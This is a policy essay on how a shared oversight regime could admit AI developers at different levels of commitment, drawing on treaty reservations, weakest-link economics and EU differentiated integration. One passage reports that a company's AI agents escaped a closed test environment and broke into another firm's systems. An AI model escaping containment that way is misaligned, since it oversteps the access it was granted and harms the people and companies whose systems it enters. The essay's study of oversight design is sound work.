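# Graduated participation in shared oversight of AI developers

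## What graduated participation means and why AI developers might use it

Graduated participation means that parties can join the same regime at different levels, each with its own obligations and rights. A regime is a set of rules that several parties accept, together with the bodies and procedures that apply them. The parties here are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The safety rules cover what a company tests, what it tells outsiders, whom it lets in to check, and when it holds back.

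Shared oversight means that a body or group of evaluators checks several developers under common rules, and no single developer controls the checkers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a small example. Each participating company gave METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts could appear, and METR published a joint account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want something more permanent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a plan for a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety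 Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight.

A level of participation is a set of obligations and rights that a member accepts as a whole, so a company cannot combine the rights of one level with the obligations of another. A core commitment applies to members at every level, and none may opt out of it. Dilution is the weakening of core or higher-level commitments because less committed members take part. Those members may openly vote to soften a rule, or evaluators may, out of habit, come to treat the least that any member does as normal practice.

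### Developers A, B and C

Three imaginary companies serve from here on to make the range of commitment concrete.

Developer A lets independent evaluators work inside the company, and promises to slow its training if its main rivals do the same. Its evaluators are "embedded", meaning they have continuing, employee-like access to its systems and practices. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what that requires in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for several evaluating organisations. The company should not own any of them or tie their pay to their findings. The evaluators should be safe from retaliation and free to publish, subject only to time-limited redactions. They should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties, and be able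 to talk to staff one-to-one.

Real companies find this hard to grant. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other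 employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which seems to me the more serious gap for an oversight regime. A membership list that recorded only "has embedded evaluators" would not distinguish OpenAI's pilot from developer A.

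Developer B accepts testing before release and reports serious incidents. Such testing is now fairly common. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of deception, long autonomous work and offensive hacking, among other things. B's evaluators see a model shortly before its public release, but they do not see models that B uses only internally, which can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. If something similar happened at B, a regime would learn of it afterward, through B's duty to report incidents.

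Developer C publishes a safety policy but takes no other part in shared oversight. Outsiders can read and criticise the policy and compare it with whatever becomes public about C's conduct, but they cannot establish whether C follows it.

### Why developers accept different things

Part of the difference comes from how a company earns its money. A firm that depends on selling access to its newest model loses sales with every week of extra testing, while a firm with a large advertising business can wait longer. Testing can also raise revenue, since business customers may pay more for a model that independent reviewers have examined.

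Developers differ more sharply in whether they publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A developer can withdraw a model if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published. A duty to switch off a dangerous system therefore means much less for a developer that publishes weights, or is impossible to fulfil once the files are out. Developers also disagree on whether publication is a danger or a public good. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's name was missing from an open letter in favour of open models. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position, in which it warned of misuse for cyber and biological attacks but denied that it had ever advocated a ban.

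A lead over rivals can make a company more or less willing to join shared oversight. The leading company can give up some of its lead to be more cautious, while a company in fourth place may feel it cannot. But the leader also has the most valuable secrets to lose to a visiting evaluator, and the company in fourth place may welcome a slowdown that binds the leader.

Home jurisdiction matters because governments ask for different things and distrust each other's inspectors. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)*, a study of possible global bodies, notes that states may fear international inspections would expose their secrets to adversaries. A company may also accept from its own government what it declines elsewhere. Google and Meta are among the six signatories of the White House accord on AI controls, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI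 safety and security* reports that neither has signed the French-led "Paris call for AI safety and security", which OpenAI and Anthropic did sign. Developers also responded differently to Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused the whole code. These examples don't prove that jurisdiction was the motive, but they do show that a company's willingness to be overseen depends on who oversees it and for what.

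Last comes the company's view of the risk. A board that thinks catastrophe unlikely will see an embedded evaluator mostly as a cost.

### The cost of slowing alone

Even developers that take the risk seriously hesitate to act on it alone. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that had 1,324 signatures by Willison's count of 2 August. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They write that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. But they say each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to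 support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing development deliberately. The signatories do not call for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for use if one ever becomes necessary.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the structure of the problem in its title. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race, and give the outcomes some invented scores:

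- if both slow down, each gets 3;
- if both race, each gets 1;
- if only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4.

A company scores one point more by racing, whatever the other company does (4 rather than 3 if the other slows down, 1 rather than 0 if it races). Both therefore race and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had slowed down. Developer A's promise is conditional because promising to slow down only if the rival does too, with some way of checking, protects the careful company from scoring 0.

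The statement is evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but they may overstate the pressure because they have some interest in describing their own conduct as forced. Companies do sometimes hold back on their own. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had led OpenAI to pause its own training. But a pause to repair a company's own safeguards is easier to justify to investors than a long one for everybody's benefit. Axios also reports the fear that an American slowdown would cede the frontier to China.

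The signatures also give a rough idea of how views differ between companies. Another post, thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count that Andrew Trask made on the evening of publication. He counted 546 signatures at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its laboratory DeepMind (1.9%). Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, and employees who did not sign may not have heard of the statement. I think the figures show only that support was broad and uneven.

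Some critics, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the same post, question whether strengthening oversight would solve the problem at all. The objection is strongest at the lower levels, where publishing a policy or letting someone test a model may reveal a danger without obliging anyone to stop. Of the three imaginary companies, only A has promised to change its pace.

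### The dilemma

If a regime demanded A's duties from every member, B and C would stay out, and on the evidence of November 2026, OpenAI's first pilot would not qualify either. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it may be for states to reach consensus. A small group of willing members decides faster but may find it harder to recruit others later. The companies that stay out may also be the ones whose models most need monitoring.

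If the regime instead required only what C accepts, everyone could join, but the regime would neither require nor protect A's evaluators and B's tests. Ten AI companies joined the Paris call voluntarily. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the call's contents but expects it to fail because there are no regulators to follow it up.

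Graduated participation lets each company take on the duties it can bear, but members may gradually move to the lowest level. Suppose membership at any level gives a company a reputational benefit of 10, and the burden of the duties is 6 at A's level, 3 at B's and 1 at C's. A then has a net benefit of 4 at its current level but would have 9 at C's. To keep A in place, the higher level must bring at least 5 more than the lowest one, whether in privileges, public credit or the company's own conviction that the duties are worth having. If customers and regulators see only the word "member", most of that extra benefit disappears.

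I think whether a low level of participation does harm depends mainly on who joins at that level. If C would otherwise have stayed outside, its published policy is a gain, even if a small one. But if B gives up pre-release testing because C's level is available, the regime loses testing it would otherwise have had. The membership list could look the same in both cases.

### Arrangements that look similar

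Many rules apply only above a threshold. A law might require incident reports from every company that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, whether or not the company agrees. Under such rules, a company's duties depend on a measurable fact about the company or its model. In graduated participation, by contrast, each member accepts a level. A regime can combine the two, for instance by closing C's level to any company whose models pass a certain capability threshold. Such thresholds are hard to set because frontier models soon become outdated and widely available.

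Separate agreements also produce different duties for different companies. Terms can vary widely even within one company, as OpenAI's agreements with its assessors show. Apollo sends a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations, which test for things like deception and manipulation. These contracts place no duties on Google, and no core commitment connects them to whatever another developer signs, so ten of them would provide a good deal of oversight without forming a shared regime.

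A transition period gives some members more time to take on the same duties as the rest, and the difference ends when the period does. C, by contrast, may stay at its level permanently. The White House accord has neither a transition period nor separate levels. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports common dates for all six signatories, including an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The distinction can blur in practice, because a regime that keeps extending a latecomer's deadline has created an undeclared lower level.

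### What any design must settle

Anyone who drafts a regime for A, B and C together has six questions to answer.

- What is core? If every member must report serious incidents, C has to accept that duty or stay outside. If the core stops at publishing a policy, C comes in and the core asks very little of anyone.
- Who may choose which level? With a free choice, the company with the most dangerous models can sit beside C.
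- What does each level earn? A bears the highest costs and needs some reason to go on bearing them.
- Who votes on which rules? C might have a say on the core and none on how A's evaluators work, or it might have an equal vote on everything.
- Who checks, and with what access? An evaluator that depends on A for its income may hesitate to embarrass A. C's policy needs a checker too, if anyone is to know that C follows it.
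- How do members move? B may want to rise a level before it can meet every duty there, and A may want to step down on the day its evaluators find something serious.

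## Which commitments must bind every member

A commitment is core only if no member may drop it and stay in the regime, whether through an exemption on joining, a move to a lower level or a later side deal. Suppose members A, B and C all test their models before release. Testing is common practice among them, but it is a core commitment only if none of them may stop while remaining a member.

A core commitment can still be conditional. A rule might require any member holding a model above a certain capability to protect the model's weights against theft. That rule is core even in a year when only A holds such a model, because B and C have also accepted it and will have to follow it as soon as they train one.

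Each duty that binds every member makes membership more burdensome for C, so the drafters need a way to choose which duties to include. Treaty lawyers ask whether the agreement would still serve a purpose if one party were exempt from a duty. Economists ask whether the other members could make up for the missing effort. The duties chosen by these two tests only partly overlap.

### The test in treaty law

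States often join treaties with reservations, which are declarations that a provision will not apply to them or will apply only in a changed form. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official text from the British foreign ministry, FCDO 1980) allows reservations by default. Under Article 19, however, a state may not make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or that falls outside the treaty's own list of permitted reservations. Where the treaty leaves the matter open, a state may not make a reservation that is "incompatible with the object and purpose of the treaty".

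The phrase goes back to the International Court of Justice's 1951 *Advisory Opinion Concerning Reservations to the Convention* on genocide. The judges thought that an objection to a minor reservation should not shut a state out completely. But they held that the parties could not have meant to "sacrifice the very object of the Convention" to gain more members.

Under *Reservations to Treaties*, the guidelines that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2011, a reservation fails the test if it affects an essential element necessary to the treaty's "general tenour" in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing.

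Suppose a regime's founding text says its purpose is to let outsiders verify how developers control their most capable systems. C offers to join and to follow its published safety policy, provided that nobody checks. The Commission does not treat an exemption from monitoring as incompatible in itself, but it does if the treaty's purpose is to put that monitoring into effect, so C's exemption would fail. If the founders had written only that members "promote responsible AI", C could defend almost any exemption. The founders therefore decide much of what is core when they write the purpose clause, perhaps without noticing.

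Lawyers can disagree for decades about which treaty commitments must bind every member. A scholar named Becker argues that going to the International Court of Justice is optional under the Genocide Convention, because many states joined while refusing Article IX, which gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes. The University of Birmingham's *From Rwanda to Sudan* (2025) discusses this argument and responds that only an analysis of state practice and treaty law could settle the matter.

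### Who applies the test

The Vienna Convention mostly leaves it to the other parties to judge a state's reservations to a treaty. Under Article 20, a state that makes a reservation normally becomes a party as soon as one other state accepts the reservation, and a state that does not object within twelve months counts as having accepted it. Objecting has little effect, because the treaty still comes into force between the two states unless the objecting state expressly refuses. If it does come into force, the disputed provision does not apply between them to the extent of the reservation, which is roughly what the reserving state wanted.

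If one country joins a trade treaty but reserves the right to tax its neighbour's wine, a neighbour that objects is released from the same duty and can tax that country's wine too. Human rights treaties offer no such remedy, because a government owes those duties to the people under its rule and cannot punish a foreign government by mistreating its own citizens. Other governments therefore have little reason to object to a reservation, and some diplomatic reason not to.

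The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, tried to fill the gap with *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994). It counted effective supervision as part of the treaty's purpose. It argued that nobody can safely read silence as approval, and that it "necessarily falls to the Committee" to decide whether a reservation is compatible. The US government answered that this contradicted the Covenant's scheme and stripped the parties of any role in deciding their own obligations. The UK government was more polite, but noted that the Committee's general comments are not legally binding.

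Under the International Law Commission's guidelines, a monitoring body may assess a reservation, but its assessment has no more legal force than the document that contains it. A body with power to settle disputes can bind the parties to the dispute before it. A reservation that fails the purpose test is void even if other states have accepted it. The state that made it normally stays bound by the treaty without the reservation, though it may declare at any time that it does not want to be bound on those terms. These rules help only if someone with authority rules on the case. A draft before the Commission in 2011 expressed concern at the "large number" of reservations that appeared to break the rules. The Commission has also recorded the view that the purpose test is "a mere doctrinal assertion", useful to states only as guidance.

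Developers would be tempted to keep quiet as well. Developer A wins no customers by objecting to C's exemption, and it may want one of its own next year. But the Vienna Convention governs treaties between states, and even states can replace most of these rules. Companies can write a contract under which nobody gets an exemption from the core, a named body rules on disputed cases, and silence is not consent. When a few states negotiate a treaty and each joins on the condition that all apply the whole of it, the Convention itself allows a reservation only if every party accepts it. The few companies at the frontier look more like that group than like the large membership of a human rights treaty.

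The purpose test also limits members that want to do more. Article 41 lets some parties change a treaty among themselves if they leave the others' rights and duties intact and do not alter a provision essential to its purpose. Developers at A's level could agree on stricter rules for their embedded evaluators, but not to send their incident reports only to each other. The EU's treaties put comparable limits on enhanced cooperation, the procedure by which at least nine member states go further together.

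### Risks that depend on the least careful developer

The legal test starts from a purpose somebody has already chosen. Economics can help with the earlier question of which purposes need everybody's effort.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude anyone from it. Most had assumed that individual contributions to such a good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities: the smallest contribution may determine what everyone gets ("weakest-link"), or the largest may ("best-shot"). If A, B and C have hypothetical effort scores of 9, 6 and 2, the result is 17 when efforts add up, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If A raises its effort to 10, the weakest-link result is still 2.

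The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, sorts the problems that countries share in much the same way. A review of the book gives the example of Monaco and Montenegro, whose greenhouse gas emissions are so small that the world can limit climate change without their help. But a disease can't be eradicated if even one country fails to eliminate it, as Barrett notes in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

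Neither economist had AI in mind, and AI risks don't all fall under one heading. Theft of model weights comes close to a pure weakest-link risk, because a thief who wants a certain capability will go to whichever developer guards such a model worst. If A, B and C hold equally capable models, A's excellent security protects A's trade secrets but doesn't stop the thief from getting the capability from B or C. This holds only when the models are close substitutes. If C is two years behind, a thief who robs C gets a less capable model. If some developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, nobody needs to steal one, so a core duty to guard weights does little to contain that capability unless the core also limits publication.

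Agents that escape a test environment are a mixed case. If the yearly chance of an escape is 1% at A, 2% at B and 20% at C, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 22.4%. Halving A's risk would lower this combined chance only to 22.0%, while halving C's would lower it to 12.7%. Whether the regime should care about the combined chance depends on how bad one escape can be. If each escape does limited damage, the harms add up like pollution, and a small developer with few agents contributes little. If a single escape could do irreversible damage, the combined chance is what matters, and it depends mostly on C.

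*Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) analyses such mixtures using what economists call the CES form, which combines efforts x₁, x₂ and so on as (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + …)^(1/r). When r = 1, this is the plain sum. As r falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smallest effort, which is the pure weakest-link case. Drafters do not need to estimate r, but it helps them to know that "weakest-link" is a matter of degree.

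Shared safety research is nearly the opposite of theft. If one laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it, even if C contributed nothing. Barrett's example is the polio vaccine, which Americans developed for their own use and the rest of the world then adopted. This kind of research doesn't need a core commitment, but somebody still has to pay for it. Hirshleifer concluded that voluntary effort falls furthest short under the best-shot rule, where the largest single contribution determines the result.

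Incident reports help measure how often safeguards fail, and they warn other developers. For measurement, ninety reports out of a hundred show most of the pattern, provided the missing ten are not the worst. For warning, reporting can be a weakest-link problem, because one concealed incident may leave every other developer open to the same failure. Barrett's chapter describes how Chinese authorities kept the SARS outbreak secret and the disease spread around the world within weeks. International health rules bound China but required reports of only three diseases: plague, cholera and yellow fever. A core duty to report AI incidents should therefore not be limited to a list of known incident types.

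### From weakest links to binding duties

The argument for putting duties against weakest-link risks in the core has four premises:

1. For some risks, the least careful developer largely determines how safe everyone is.
2. The other developers cannot make up for its carelessness.
3. Left to itself, that developer will take too little care.
4. A duty that binds every member would make it take more.

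Premise 1 holds for theft among developers with comparable models, and for escapes if a single escape could be catastrophic. It doesn't hold for developers of every size, which is a reason to tie the duty to a model's capability.

Premise 2 is only partly true. People can prepare for a failure that they cannot prevent. Barrett expects countries that fear a bioterrorist attack to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Companies can likewise harden their networks against someone else's escaped agents. Careful members can also fund precautions for careless ones. Some poor countries could not eliminate smallpox alone, so the campaign used about $100 million of outside money, and the world gained roughly $1.35 billion a year from eradication. Despite that return, countries contributed little voluntarily, and the campaign nearly failed. A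 could likewise give C its security tools, but this would not help if C were already able to secure its systems and unwilling to do so.

Hirshleifer's own result counts against premise 3. He found that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are summed, because a member that cuts its own effort also cuts what it receives. In laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed the theory's prediction that free-riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

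This reassurance depends on what each developer expects the others to do. Suppose each of the three developers gains 2 for every unit of the lowest effort among them and loses 1 for every unit of effort it makes itself. If A expects the others to make an effort of 5, it does best to make 5 as well, because dropping to 4 would save 1 and lose 2. But if A expects C to make no effort, A does best to make none either. Any common level is stable, including zero, so a binding rule is useful mainly because everyone then knows which level to expect.

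If effort instead costs C 3 per unit, perhaps because C is short of money, C makes no effort whatever the others do, even though each unit would bring the three companies a total of 6 and cost them a total of 5. Only an enforceable duty or a payment changes that. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg study participants who know only their own costs, as rival laboratories do, and find several possible outcomes, all inefficient. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for AI developers, but it rests more on differences in cost and on mistrust than on ordinary free-riding.

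Premise 4 depends on who joins. Barrett's chapter warns that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, because these goods need universal participation and joining a treaty is voluntary. If a developer D stays outside with a comparable model and poor security, A, B and C have taken on burdens for little gain. If D stayed out because the core was too demanding, a less demanding core would have been safer.

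A reduced form of the argument still holds. The strongest candidates for the core are duties that guard against weakest-link risks, in the mildest version that still works, and they should apply to any member whose models are capable enough to matter. Under the legal test, some way of checking compliance must also be core, because otherwise C could accept the duties but exempt itself from verification.

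### A narrow core and the bank rules behind it

In July 2026 the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace published a similar proposal for states, *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper that Stauffacher (2026) prepared with the help of Anthropic's Claude. He wants binding international rules only for extreme risks that cross borders: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Technical cooperation, such as shared evaluation methods and common formats for incident reports, would be voluntary. National governments would keep control of everything else, from rules on content to industrial policy. He argues that rivals can agree on the binding rules because no country gives up much by avoiding outcomes that would endanger every country, and because the rules depend on what a system can do, regardless of who built it.

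The core would cover systems that were trained with roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations, ten to a hundred times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and that show capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". The second condition is a mistake if weakest-link risks are the concern, because a careless developer that merely catches up with the leader would escape the rules, even though its model would be just as useful to a thief. Stauffacher's recommendations instead use the phrase "demonstrated frontier capabilities", which would include a developer that catches up. He also names the risks and the systems but does not list what developers must do about them, so much of the hard negotiation remains.

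Stauffacher takes banking as his model, but he describes the response to the 2008 crisis too narrowly. He says it set common rules only for banks whose collapse could bring down the world's financial system, and left each country in control of everything else in banking. Basel III, the standards that central banks and supervisors negotiated after the crisis, sets minimum requirements for all internationally active banks. Each must hold common equity, broadly its shareholders' own money, worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a further buffer. Globally important banks must hold more on top of that, starting at 1% and rising with their importance. The "extra capital requirements" Stauffacher mentions are additions to this common minimum.

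The Basel Committee scores large banks on their size, cross-border activity, links with other institutions, complexity, and how hard their services would be to replace. Supervisors can then use their judgement to adjust the result. A bank does not choose its own category. The Committee's standards are not a treaty and have no legal force until each country writes them into its own rules.

For A, B and C, the real arrangement is more instructive than Stauffacher's version. It combines minimum duties for a wide group with extra duties that grow with the danger a member poses. This supports making the higher levels of a regime compulsory for developers with the most dangerous models, even if they don't want to take part, but it doesn't support leaving everyone below the top threshold without common rules.

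### When the least willing member sets the core

Suppose member A would accept a core of strictness 9, B would accept 6 and C would accept only 2. If each has a veto, they will agree on a core of strictness 2. Consensus also follows the weakest-link rule, so members are likely to get the weakest duties on the risks where the weakest performance matters most. Barrett writes that negotiators had to weaken the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases to get countries to join, and the United States still did not ratify it. Strengthening the core later is no easier, because under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention an amendment does not bind a party that refuses it, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

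Limiting the commitments that bind every member to a narrow core partly solves this problem. C may veto anything above 2 for a package that covers its whole business but accept 6 for the security of its weights alone. If C refuses even that, the regime needs a way around its veto.

A and B could fix the core commitments before they admit anyone else. They would settle on 6, and C could join on those terms or stay out. This works if C values membership, but it fails with a developer that is content to stay outside. It also lets the founders write rules that suit themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, and as its founders they could include duties that are easy for them to meet but much harder for smaller competitors.

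A legislature can make the core commitments law without C's consent. Barrett observes that states can tax and regulate, while no institution has such powers over states. The EU has taken a similar approach to AI, with a voluntary code on top of the AI Act's binding duties. But a law protects against weakest-link risks only where it applies, and C can lobby legislators as well as negotiators.

The members could also agree at the start that a majority may tighten the core commitments later. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that harm the ozone layer, partly works this way. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority of the parties can speed up the reductions for chemicals already on the list, and the decision binds all parties. The World Health Organization uses a softer method. Regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member state except those that expressly reject them,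 so a reluctant government cannot stay out simply by not signing.

C may decline to join if it expects A and B to outvote it, or it may leave when they do. A majority can also loosen the core, particularly once more members like C have joined. The founders could guard against this by letting a majority tighten the core but requiring unanimity to loosen it. A could then block any loosening on its own, but C would know before joining that it could not veto stricter rules.

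## How European bodies combine different levels of membership

European Union law applies in principle to all 27 member states, but over decades the EU has agreed to a long list of exceptions that let some members decline particular rules. Political scientists call this differentiated integration. *Opting out from European Union legislation* (Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues, 2017) counts a case whenever a law formally exempts at least one member from a rule that the others must follow. A government that quietly ignores a rule doesn't appear in its figures, although the result may look the same from outside.

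Few governments set out to build a system with different levels of membership. InDivEU's *Fact sheets* (2021), from a research project on such systems, report that governments seldom mention them. When they do, they usually present them as a tool for a particular policy or as second best to uniform rules.

### Time, group and subject

By the mid-1990s academics and politicians had proposed about thirty models for a European Union with uneven membership. In 1996 the political scientist Alexander Stubb sorted them by whether members differ in when they adopt a rule, which group they belong to, or which subjects they take part in.

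In multi-speed integration, all members accept the same goal but some reach it later. The standard example is the euro, which twenty-one states use. Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden must adopt it once they meet the entry conditions, which include low inflation, a budget deficit of no more than 3% of GDP and two years in a mechanism that ties their currency to the euro.

In variable geometry, some states integrate further and accept that others may never follow. DiCE's *What is differentiated integration and what is differentiation?*, a glossary from the University of Oslo, describes the resulting differences in status as permanent. The Schengen area began this way. In 1985 five states that wanted to abolish checks at their shared borders signed an agreement outside the European Community's institutions, because not all members agreed that the Community had the power to abolish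 them. The Treaty of Amsterdam brought Schengen into EU law in 1997, with opt-outs for Britain and Ireland. States that join the Union now have to accept Schengen, much as they have to accept the euro.

Integration à la carte lets members choose which policy areas to join. Denmark stays out of the euro and out of EU law on justice and home affairs. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000 by 53.2% to 46.8%, and in 2015 they voted against replacing the blanket exemption on justice with a right to opt in case by case. Ireland has that right and usually opts in. It remains outside Schengen's open borders to keep its border with Northern Ireland open, but it has joined Schengen's system for sharing police data.

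À la carte membership is hard to reconcile with fixed levels, because members have to accept each level as a package. Britain got around this with the EU's older police and criminal justice laws, which it had the right to leave only all together. It left them all in 2014 and then rejoined the ones it wanted. The EU's code of practice for AI is à la carte from the start, since a developer can sign a single chapter.

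### Members that cannot and members that will not

Two states may have the same exemption for different reasons. *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2014) distinguishes instrumental exemptions, which ease a new member's entry, from constitutional exemptions, which protect a state's sovereignty. A poor country may need an instrumental exemption if it accepts the EU's waste treatment standards but will take ten years to meet them. Denmark's exemption from the euro is constitutional, because Denmark could easily meet the conditions but does not want to give up its currency.

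*Explaining differentiation in European Union treaties*, a later statistical study by Winzen and Schimmelfennig, examines which countries got exemptions, and in which policy areas, over about twenty years of treaty negotiations, from Maastricht to Croatia's accession. When members revised the main treaties, the exemptions went to countries where many citizens identify only with their own nation, and they concerned what the literature calls core state powers, such as money, borders and policing. When new members joined, exemptions went mostly to poorer countries and also covered the single market. The evidence for national identity was clearer than the evidence for wealth.

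The study also shows that a state can be outside a policy because others keep it out. Treaty changes require unanimity, so a reluctant member can threaten a veto to obtain an opt-out. A candidate has no veto and usually needs the Union more than the Union needs it. Existing members can therefore delay its workers' right to move freely or phase in its farm subsidies. They kept Bulgaria and Romania out of Schengen after both joined the Union in 2007, and ended the last land border checks only in 2025.

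It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a country is unable to move to fuller membership or unwilling to. Sweden has no opt-out from the euro, so it is formally still on its way to joining. But a country must take part in the exchange-rate mechanism before it can adopt the euro, and taking part is voluntary. By not entering the mechanism, Sweden has been able to stay out of the euro for as long as it likes.

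Developer C could do the same. If C lacks the staff to host evaluators, a regime can give it a deadline and some help, but if C objects to outside evaluators on principle, it will only respond to a deadline by asking for extensions. The Swedish case suggests that the regime should test C by asking it to accept a date and a series of mandatory steps.

### Rules for a group that goes further

A has the opposite problem because it wants more oversight than B or C. The EU handles this through enhanced cooperation, which lets some members use the Union's institutions to adopt a law that binds only them. Article 20 of the Treaty on European Union and Articles 326 to 334 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union set out the procedure.

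The interested states first apply to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If the Commission makes a proposal, the European Parliament must consent. The Council, where the governments sit, then authorises the group, normally by a qualified majority of all members. States that intend to stay out therefore also vote, but none can block the group alone. The exception is foreign policy, where the Council must be unanimous.

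The treaties attach a number of safeguards:

- The procedure is a last resort, for cases where the Union as a whole cannot reach the goal within a reasonable period.
- At least nine states must take part.
- The cooperation must not undermine the internal market, discriminate in trade between members or distort competition between them.
- The group must respect the rights and obligations of the states outside it, and those states must not obstruct the group.
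- Any member may join later if it meets the conditions and accepts what the group has already adopted.
- All members may join the discussion in the Council, but only participants vote.

The unitary patent tested the last-resort rule. For years members could not agree on the languages for a single European patent. In 2011 the Council let 25 of the then 27 states go ahead in English, French and German. Spain and Italy sued, arguing that the real purpose was to shut them out of the negotiations. The EU's Court of Justice dismissed both cases in 2013, holding that a deadlock can justify the procedure regardless of what caused it, and that the Council is best placed to judge whether a deadlock exists. The safeguard is therefore weaker than it sounds, because most of the governments making that judgement also want to go ahead. Italy joined the patent in 2015, but Spain still has not.

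The rules on late entry have worked better. A state that wants to join a group applies to the Commission, which has four months to confirm that it meets the conditions or to tell it what is missing. If the Commission reviews the application again and still refuses, the state can take the matter to the Council. The existing participants can't simply refuse entry. Greece helped to propose common rules on which country's law governs a cross-border divorce, pulled out before they were adopted, and then joined in 2014.

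The European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget, went furthest. Twenty states founded it in 2017, under a shortened version of the procedure. The Netherlands, Malta, Poland and Sweden joined later, and the Commission confirmed Hungary's entry in July 2026. Only Denmark and Ireland remain outside, and both have treaty opt-outs in that field. After nine years, the office has therefore become part of ordinary EU law, and any state that joins the Union in future will have to accept it.

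A smaller group can still fail to agree. In 2013, eleven states set out to tax financial transactions. They had to approve the tax unanimously, and the treaties let them switch to majority voting only if all of them agreed. Estonia left in 2016, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2026 without any tax having come into force.

The states that take part in enhanced cooperation normally bear its costs alone. In 2026, 24 states used it to set up a €90 billion loan fund for Ukraine, over the objections of Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. Even so, the package was complete only in April, after Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lifted a veto.

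### Who speaks and who votes

Enhanced cooperation gives the vote to the states that the rules bind. Other European arrangements bind states that have no vote at all.

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein are not in the EU, but they take part in its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The Commission consults their experts when it drafts a market law, but the countries have no vote when the Council and the Parliament adopt it. The law then applies in the three countries once a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement. The three must agree on a common position in that committee, so any one of them can hold up a law for all three. If they and the EU can't agree, the related part of the agreement may be suspended, and companies in the three countries could lose some of their access to the market. Norway's government announced in 2011 that it would refuse a directive on postal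 services, but the next government dropped the objection in 2013.

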